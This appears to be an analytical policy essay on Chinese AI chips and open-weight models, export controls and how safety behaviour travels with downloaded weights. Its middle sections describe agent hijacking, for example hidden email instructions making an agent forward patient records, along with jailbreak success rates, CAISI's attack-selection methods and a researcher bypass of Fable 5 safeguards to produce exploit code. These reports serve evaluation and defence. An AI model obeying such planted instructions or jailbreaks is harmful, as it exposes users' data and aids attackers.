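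Both statements could be true, because training has several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. In post-training, the model mostly writes many practice answers for other programs to score, which puts much the same demands on a chip as answering users. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, while DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion. The spare capacity could handle much of the post-training, but this doesn't show that Huawei's chips did any pre-training.

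According to the technical report, DeepSeek's engineers checked some of their new kernels against versions written by hand in CUDA and matched their compiler's rules to those of Nvidia's compiler so that the results would agree exactly. This suggests that much of V4's development took place on Nvidia's hardware, although DeepSeek may have checked the kernels on Nvidia's chips and then trained the model on other chips.

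### How many Ascend chips there are

Huawei can tie the world to its chips only if it can supply them. Counts of chips make Huawei look larger than it is, since its chips are less powerful. IFP took five estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 and converted them into the equivalent number of Nvidia B300s. The results ranged from 40,000 to 146,000, or 1 to 4 percent of what American companies were making. (AI Frontiers' figure of 805,000 Ascends would come to roughly 160,000 at five Ascend 910Cs to one B300, the rate that IFP's figures imply.)

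For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected production to fall to the equivalent of 62,000 B300s, while Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000. Either would be only 1 to 2 percent of American production, which was growing quickly. Both forecasts date from October 2025 and assume that controls on chipmaking equipment continue to work.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's chips to do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output of computing power would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

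Until recently Huawei also depended on foreign factories for its processors. The analyst Lennart Heim believes Huawei illegally obtained about three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC in 2024, enough for about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. IFP reports that every Ascend analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it was unclear whether China could yet make these chips in quantity by itself.

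Huawei has had few chips to spare for export, and AI Frontiers judged in December 2025 that it was unlikely to export any until it had met demand in China. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models through its cloud services. A company abroad could therefore use Huawei's Ascend chips over the internet without importing them.

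These shortages limit what buyers' behaviour can show about their preferences. A ministry that prefers Ascend chips but can't get them will buy Nvidia's, and its purchase will look like loyalty to CUDA. If a Chinese laboratory prefers Nvidia but can't get an American export licence or Beijing's permission, it will buy Ascends, which will look like a successful switch. Anthropic's use of three suppliers may partly reflect a need for more chips than any one could deliver.

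A better test would need a buyer that could get as many Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips as it wanted at known prices, such as a cloud company in the Gulf once Huawei has chips to export. Lock-in would be a good explanation if the company chose Nvidia even where Ascends produced cheaper answers, and if its customers with no CUDA code chose differently from those with a lot of it. Until then, cases where a buyer resisted political pressure are the most informative, as when DeepSeek kept Nvidia's chips for its largest models.

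### Chinese models on American servers

Chinese open-weight models have spread much further than Chinese chips. At the end of 2024 they handled 1.2 percent of the text on one third-party platform, and their share has since approached 30 percent at times, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026). That share could also fall quickly. Most of the traffic must have come from users who had recently been using other models or none, so those who switched were hardly locked in to their old models.

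Companies and governments have also built on these models. According to AI Frontiers, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the world's most popular family of open models, and many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips. Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen.

The most detailed account of the use of Chinese open models in the United States is *Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), which the House Homeland Security Committee published in November with the House's select committee on China. It found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

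The committees' case studies say more about real use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises them:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
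- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The summary doesn't name the chips in Airbnb's servers, but they are almost certainly American, since Huawei was exporting so few. In China, companies have begun to run open-weight models on Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Observatorio Global UDLAP cites V4 and Kimi K3 as models that now run on Chinese platforms. So the same families of models run on Chinese chips in China and mostly on American chips elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's popularity determines which chips people buy.

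Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro is closer to the bundle that Huang and Sacks worry about, because Huawei made both the model and the Ascend chips it was trained on. But its licence reportedly bars use in the European Union, which excludes many potential customers. These adoption figures don't count openPangu separately, so they can't show whether anyone outside China uses it. In the House's examples, Airbnb and Anysphere didn't need to buy chips from Alibaba or Moonshot to use the Chinese models those companies made.

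### Is the tie to the model, the chip or the host?

The House report compares Chinese models to the telephone equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE, but it says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Its foreword mentions several years and billions in taxpayer money when discussing the removal of foreign technology embedded in networks and infrastructure, with Huawei and ZTE as the first example. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, took the report to mean that removing the models would take that long and cost that much.

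DoorDash's evidence fits the shorter estimate. The company told investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. The slow case probably involves many instructions, tests and other software that engineers wrote to suit one model's behavior. A company under investigation by Congress has some reason to make switching sound easy. But many of DoorDash's 25 model families may be used for small jobs, because the $5,000 threshold is low.

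So some users are tied to the model for a few months, but this has little to do with the chip. If DoorDash replaced a Chinese model with an American one of similar size, it could normally use the same servers, whereas a carrier that gave up Huawei had to remove equipment from its masts.

The tie to the host is also fairly weak, because a company that has the weights can move them to another cloud provider, though it would have to test them again. Ríos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI put the same science questions to GLM-4.6, a Zhipu model, through different companies' services. Its score ranged from about 0 to 85 percent. A score near zero presumably means that a service was broken, and the differences came from each host's whole set-up, including its software. Still, the result suggests that a model can behave differently on different hosts, which gives a company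 a reason to stay with a reliable one.

A company that gave up Qwen may also have to use a weaker open model or pay for a closed one. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. That gap in quality is a good reason to stay, but it isn't lock-in, because it would disappear as soon as an American laboratory released a better open model. The committees seem to recognise this, since they recommend a national effort to build one.

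The House's argument is strongest on how hard the models are to find. Companies can download a model, change it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. A programmer who used Composer 2 was using a Moonshot model, perhaps without knowing it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending records don't help much either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy might therefore take years, mostly spent finding them, even if each company needed only a few weeks.

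Because users don't pay the developers, the developers can also demand less of them. Alibaba has no contract with Airbnb that it could cancel. If Alibaba withheld its next models, Airbnb could keep using the Qwen weights it already has while its engineers tested a replacement.

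## Tests of the safety behaviour in a downloaded model

Alibaba trained Qwen, so it still influences how Airbnb's copy behaves. How much of a developer's safety work reaches a customer through a downloaded model depends on where the developer put it.

### What comes with the weights

A developer can first choose what goes into the training data. A model trained on little text about writing malware will usually be worse at it. The developer can then train the model to behave in certain ways, for example by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. The developer keeps the data, but the effects of both steps are in the weights.

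Other safeguards are outside the model. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before the user sees them. The company that hosts the model can also monitor accounts. If someone asks for malware in ten harmless-looking parts on ten different days, the model probably won't refuse and a filter probably won't block the requests, but a host that compares them may notice.

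| Safeguard | Does a download include it? | Does it depend on the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Its effects, but usually not the data | No |
| Trained behaviour, such as refusals | Yes | Only if rounding or compression changes the answers |
| Filters | No, the host must add them | They need software that runs on the chip |
| Monitoring of accounts | No | No |

Later training can weaken whatever safeguards a download includes.

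The chip could affect safety indirectly, through the filters. A host that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to get both the main model and the filter working on the new chips, and a host in a hurry might leave the filter out. Any difficult move between chips carries this risk, whichever country made them.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tests models for two weaknesses, jailbreaking and agent hijacking. In jailbreaking, the user tries to trick the model into helping with a harmful request, perhaps by presenting a request for malware as part of a novel. In agent hijacking, a stranger attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an AI agent that sorts a nurse's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward every patient's records, and obey it. Customers want protection against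 hijacking for their own sake, but jailbreaking mostly harms other people, so developers have less commercial reason to prevent it.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean that attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time against R1-0528 and 0.5 percent against the American models, or 60 percent and 5 percent.

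When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic gives similar ranges, 95 to 100 percent and 5 to 12 percent. It also says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using their makers' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public.

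In January 2025, Cisco's researchers tried an automated jailbreak on R1 with 50 harmful requests, and R1 blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied with 96 percent, only two requests fewer than R1. A customer who downloaded Llama instead of R1 because it was American would have gained almost no extra protection against this jailbreak.

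Chinese models also differ from one another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, made by the laboratory formerly called Zhipu, was harder to hijack than other open-weight models. CAISI hid its attacks in emails, calendar events and documents and gave the attacker four goals. For each combination of hiding place and goal, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on a practice set, then tried it on new scenarios. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also had a program invent attacks tailored to each model, though for only one goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

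The results for misuse were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) without a stated malicious purpose. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 25 percent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

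These comparisons favour the American models. CAISI tested them with the filters that the public gets, but tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, as someone running the weights would probably use them. It did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that the results there might differ. Comparing the models this way is right for a hospital choosing between downloading a Chinese model and using an American one through the cloud. But it can't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because some of the American models' advantage comes from the filters.

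After its work on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploit building, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits. CAISI has since turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, according to NIST's list of CAISI's work.

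### The tester's interest

CAISI isn't a neutral judge of Chinese models. The government has renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. According to a NIST presentation (2026), the centre also aims to shape the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI, and evidence that Chinese models are unsafe helps it do so.

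The centre's numbers may still be right. It published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking even though they didn't help its case. AISI ran its own narrow tests of hacking skill and also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But AISI belongs to an American ally, and its tests covered the model's abilities, not its refusals. A tester with a stake in the result can also influence the choice of comparison more easily than the scores. The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests included no American open-weight model, which would have been the most useful comparison for someone planning to download one.

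### Censorship outside China

DeepSeek's own app sometimes begins to answer a question about Chinese politics and then erases the answer. A filter does the erasing, so it should stop when someone else hosts the model. Zeyi Yang tested this for Wired in *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) by running R1 through an American hosting company and a smaller version on a local computer. The erasing stopped, but the models still avoided some subjects or gave the Chinese government's view of them.

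CAISI found the same kind of bias in its tests of DeepSeek. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). American officials decided which answers counted as misleading, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the general finding.

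The security company CrowdStrike ran R1's full weights itself and found that political content in a request affected the code the model wrote. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when the request had no political content, and 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused about 45 percent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. The flaws may be a side effect of training the model to treat certain names as bad.

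The amount of censorship a foreign user encounters can depend on the language they use. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese-language newspaper in Malaysia might therefore notice much more censorship than an Egyptian ministry using the model in Arabic.

Of the norms in these models, political censorship is the clearest example of a product carrying a government's rule to people abroad. It reached them without a contract, a Chinese chip or any lock-in, but companies outside China can remove it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

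### When "safe" means silent

Huawei instead tried to strengthen R1's safeguards. In September 2025 it announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it made from R1 with Zhejiang University, using about 1,000 Ascend chips. According to Reuters, Huawei said the model was nearly 100 percent successful at resisting common harmful requests. Huawei counted toxic speech, incitement to illegal acts and politically sensitive content as harmful. When users disguised their requests through role-play or coded text, the success rate fell to 40 percent. Huawei put the model's overall defence rate at 83 percent, which it said was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than the rates for the original R1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

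If R1-Safe declines to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, Huawei would count the refusal as a success, and CAISI would count it as censorship. Both would approve if the model declined to help with a phishing email. Huawei's overall rate combines the two kinds of refusal in a single score, so it can't show which kind improved. A government that adopted Huawei's test along with its model would therefore be measuring protection against fraud and compliance with a Chinese rule about speech in the same number. An American label doesn't settle which refusals should count as safe either, since CAISI tests for political bias because the White House told it to.

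R1-Safe, which was trained on Ascend chips, is also the closest thing to a safety practice developed on Chinese hardware. Perplexity says it used Nvidia's software to train R1 1776. R1-Safe is censored and R1 1776 is open because the two companies trained the same starting weights on different examples, not because they used different chips. Either company could have done its training on the other's chips, though it would have had some trouble adapting the kernels.

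### Skills that Moonshot left out

Moonshot found that its models got better at hacking as it trained them more. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept ordinary programming tasks.

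Moonshot then measured the effect on a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
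| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they removed fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training had added to its score. A model that becomes very good at programming apparently becomes good at hacking too, even without security data. According to Moonshot's own figures, an attacker could also do slightly better with DeepSeek's open model.

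Moonshot stated a modest goal, "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It seems to have met this goal. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Mythos 5 in attacks on three simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. But no earlier open-weight model had reached that level, so the cuts didn't keep dangerous skills from the public.

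The removal is a better example than a refusal of a norm that spreads with a product, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal but can't supply a skill that the model never learned. Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a model with the same gaps, whatever the law in their country and whichever chips they own. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, which it considered very good at hacking. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Users received any improvements made to the weights in that time, but a company that builds its own model on GLM-5.3 is free to publish it without waiting.

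### Can the chip change a refusal?

A chip could in principle affect safety behaviour because computers round numbers. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s together first, then adding 256, gives 258. Different chips and kernels add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different scores for the next token.

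Rounding usually makes no difference, because one token scores well above the others. But if a refusal and a helpful answer have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model begins, and the rest of the answer follows from those first few words. This would probably turn some borderline refusals into helpful answers and vice versa, without making a model safer or more dangerous overall.

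Rounding can have large effects on long answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave a small model derived from R1 the same problems while varying the type and number of GPUs and how many problems they handled at once. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percentage points, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. But all the GPUs came from Nvidia, and the researchers measured success at mathematics and programming, not refusals.

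Compression is a more likely cause of changed behaviour. A hospital whose computers have little memory might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and its choice of format depends partly on what its chips support. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried five compression methods on three models and measured qualities such as fairness, privacy and resistance to harmful requests. Models stored in 4 bits did about as well as the originals. Models stored in 3 bits did significantly worse, as did models from which the researchers had deleted half the weights. In *Q-resafe*, however, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that common compression methods can weaken refusals, depending partly on the sample text used to tune the compression.

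Engineers normally check a compressed model by testing whether it's still capable. CAISI, for example, tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It checked that compression hadn't damaged the model by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics questions, but it didn't compare the refusals of the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. CAISI made a similar check when it ran DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. A model could pass these checks and still answer some requests that the original would refuse.

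No published test seems to compare refusals from identical weights on Nvidia and Ascend chips, so the size of any effect through this most direct hardware route is unknown. A small effect would be easy to miss. With CAISI's 30 hacking requests, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points. Telling a refusal rate of 90 percent from one of 88 percent would take nearly 4,000 requests on each chip, or fewer if the testers compared the two chips' answers to each request.

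The tests of Chinese models offer a rough check on how much the chip could affect safety behaviour. CAISI ran both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia chips, yet GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than V4 and answered fewer sensitive biology questions.

The two models differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the chip's effect. But it suggests that models running on one company's chips needn't all meet the same standard of behaviour. A proper test would run the same weights on both companies' chips, in the same number format and without filters. DeepSeek's serving software runs on both, which makes that practical.

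## What export rules and contracts let a supplier demand

A supplier can still write safety practices into the terms of a sale, even if they don't come with the chip. Its power to do so comes from the buyer's cost of switching and from its own freedom to refuse the sale unless the buyer accepts a condition. A buyer can face one without the other. A ministry buying its first AI chips has no code to convert, but the US government can refuse an export licence unless the ministry guards its data centre and checks who uses it. A hospital that can't afford to leave Nvidia may owe it only money, because its contract requires nothing else.

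A buyer will accept a condition if it is less of a burden than going elsewhere. For a new buyer, the limit is how much better the supplier's product is than the best alternative. An existing customer will accept more, because leaving also means the expense of switching.

### Four ways to supply AI

What a supplier can enforce depends on what it still controls after the deal.

| | What the supplier can see | What it can require | What it can withdraw |
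|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sold outright | Almost nothing after delivery, unless the chip reports its location | Conditions agreed before the sale, such as security and customer checks | Later chips, repairs and software updates |
| Chip rented through a cloud | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses | Identity checks and limits on use | Access to the chips, at once |
| Model reached through an online service | Requests and answers, within its privacy terms | Filters, monitoring and rules of use | Access to the model, at once |
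| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Licence terms, if it can find and sue the user | Later releases only |

For countries that aren't close American allies, IFP prefers renting chips to selling them. An American cloud company can check its customers' identities, record roughly how they use the chips and cut off their access. A seller can see and control much less once a chip is abroad. American export law still applies to the chip, and its owner will eventually want newer ones, but the seller probably won't notice a breach, and withholding future chips doesn't stop the buyer from misusing those it already has.

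Even a cloud company doesn't normally see the answers its customers' models give. To reassure foreign governments about privacy, IFP also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's data while processing it. The better this shielding works, the less the cloud company can learn about the safeguards on a customer's model.

The company that runs a model as an online service has the most control. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody can impose this condition on a user of downloaded weights. American export rules also exempt software that its developer has already distributed widely, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points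 out.

### What Washington has required

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, was the broadest attempt to attach conditions to AI chip sales. It let about 18 close allies buy freely, in effect barred sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and capped sales to everyone else. Companies could exceed the caps if they met security standards for their buildings, staff and networks. Governments could raise their countries' caps by aligning their export controls and technology security with America's. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open-weight ones. These conditions aimed to prevent theft and the transfer of chips to banned buyers, so a data centre could have met the security standards while running a model with no safeguards.

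In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later GAO, Congress's auditor, found that this announcement was not a final action, though many accounts treat it as the end of the rule. The rule's worldwide conditions on AI chips stayed in the federal code for 22 months, until November 2026, and the government never enforced them.

Legal documents can show what a government required, but not what anyone did in response. That takes other evidence, such as inspections or chip teardowns. Analysts who took apart Huawei's chips, for example, found dies made by TSMC, although American rules were supposed to stop TSMC from making them for Huawei.

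The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the Diffusion rule and introduced narrower controls. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't import. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply these companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

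The bureau's summary of the new rule mentions licences, checks on who owns each customer, and reports to the government, but no safety practices or model evaluations. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls. This is an attempt to influence other countries' export enforcement, not their AI safety rules. However, the rule already depends partly on what a customer runs, because an exemption still lets Chinese companies rent the chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. A future licence could similarly require a safety test. Some existing licences may already do so, but this is hard to check because the government normally keeps individual licences confidential.

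The terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China were more detailed. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy them if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Under the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule, China could receive at most half as much H200 computing power as American customers. The rule also barred military use and required buyers to check who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export, but it tested only the hardware's specifications. A Chinese developer could therefore train a new model on H200s without letting any American tester examine the model.

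Washington might have struggled to demand more, because a supplier has little leverage over customers whose government would prefer them to buy elsewhere. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese officials discouraged laboratories from buying H200s in order to direct demand towards Chinese chips.

The Gulf agreements of May 2025 involved more willing buyers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to align its national-security rules with America's and to prevent diversion. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Anton Leicht writes in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the UAE's deal also obliges it not to switch to Chinese suppliers. These published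 or reported terms protect American chips and market share, but none of them requires a safety evaluation.

An earlier contract with G42 may have gone further. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies said they had given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about secure and "responsible" AI development. A contract can therefore at least mention safety, but the companies haven't published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether it required particular tests or only made general commitments.

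IFP notes that American officials worked intensively for a year on the UAE agreements, and doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is supposed to be more standardised. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications, and the government helps those it selects with finance, licences and diplomacy. Each package must include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems". A company might satisfy this by protecting its agents from hijacking, but the wording doesn't mention refusals of dangerous requests or tests for dangerous abilities.

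The Commerce Department was supposed to invite proposals for the programme by October 2025 and was months late when IFP published its advice. The programme's funding is also limited. According to IFP, the two agencies most likely to finance it can commit about $305 billion over six years, which must also cover energy, transport and other projects. America's largest cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Even if the programme required safety tests, most American AI abroad would probably be sold outside it.

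Location checks would restore a little of the oversight that a chip's seller loses after the sale. In the usual design, the chip answers a coded message from a server in a known place, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia and not in Shanghai. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look farther away, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere.

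The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. IFP suggests them for countries with a high risk of smuggling and notes that Nvidia has already built location verification for its Blackwell chips. The checks would show where a chip was but not which model it was running, so they would enforce only rules against diverting chips.

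In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule would have let the US government attach a safety condition to almost every sale, but it would also have given every buyer a reason to look for another supplier.

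### The argument for promoting exports

Supporters of export promotion mostly expect influence to come from long relationships, not contract clauses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States has a "closing window" to become the world's default supplier. The foundation, a Washington think tank, doesn't expect the market to achieve this alone, because buyers often can't judge what AI will be worth to them, American companies have trouble coordinating and financing whole packages, and the most profitable customers may not be the most strategic ones. It wants the government to help with these problems, concentrating on treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South, so that American technology and standards are in place before China can offer a credible alternative.

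Leicht, who writes about AI policy, openly wants buyers to become dependent on American technology. He argues that buyers would benefit too, because a company that wants to keep them as customers for decades has a reason to talk them out of bad projects. Many governments want to buy chips for projects that make little sense, such as training a leading model in a country with record-high electricity prices, and a company that only wants to sell chips has no reason to dissuade them. He also hopes that the United States and China will settle their AI rivalry through trade and spheres of influence rather than war.

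IFP's proposal comes closest to exporting an evaluation regime. It suggests that packages include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit" of software and the hardware to run it. A government could use the toolkit to test whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, resists jailbreaks and complies with local law. Confidential computing would let the government test a closed American model without seeing its weights. The tests could follow NIST and CAISI standards, an approach IFP describes as "effectively exporting American standards alongside American technology".

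This idea is promising because buyers would get something they want. A health ministry choosing between two models would like to know which is easier to trick, and it may not trust the seller's answer. But the toolkit would be only part of an evaluation regime, because the buyer would still decide whether to run the tests and what to do when a model failed. The buyer also doesn't need American chips to run American tests. Britain's Inspect, the evaluation platform that IFP suggests as a model for CAISI's, is free to download. A country could use it to test a Chinese model running on Huawei's chips, so the standard might spread further without the package.

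IFP also suggests judging the programme by how quickly data centres open, how heavily customers use them, whether customers renew their contracts and how much private investment it attracts. An official judged by those measures would have no reason to insist on a safety condition that might lose a sale.

The most obvious objection is that subsidised data centres could run Chinese models, and Dean Ball, the order's main author, accepts it. IFP itself warns that hardware-only sales let Chinese companies put their own software on top. The government could forbid this by contract, as the UAE's deal reportedly does for Chinese suppliers, but Leicht warns that doing so too often would deter the buyers who care most about independence. He suggests letting importers run open-source models after a while. This would make the deals more attractive, but it would also let in Chinese models unless American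 open models were better.

Promoting exports can also conflict with controlling them. IFP names Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia among the contested markets where the programme should concentrate. The November rule now requires licences for chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, as well as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk of smuggling. It exempts chips for companies headquartered in America if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian firm that wants to own chips therefore faces more paperwork than an American cloud company that wants to rent chips to it. This favours renting, which leaves Washington with the most control over the hardware, but it may also make buyers more interested in China's offer. IFP describes Chinese boxes that combine hardware, software and an open model such as DeepSeek's or Qwen. Most go to customers in China, but Huawei and iFlytek advertise one in nearly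 70 other countries. A buyer who owns both the chips and the weights can keep using them whatever the supplier later decides.

### Washington switches off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

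The two sides disagree about whether this was justified. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said this could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7.

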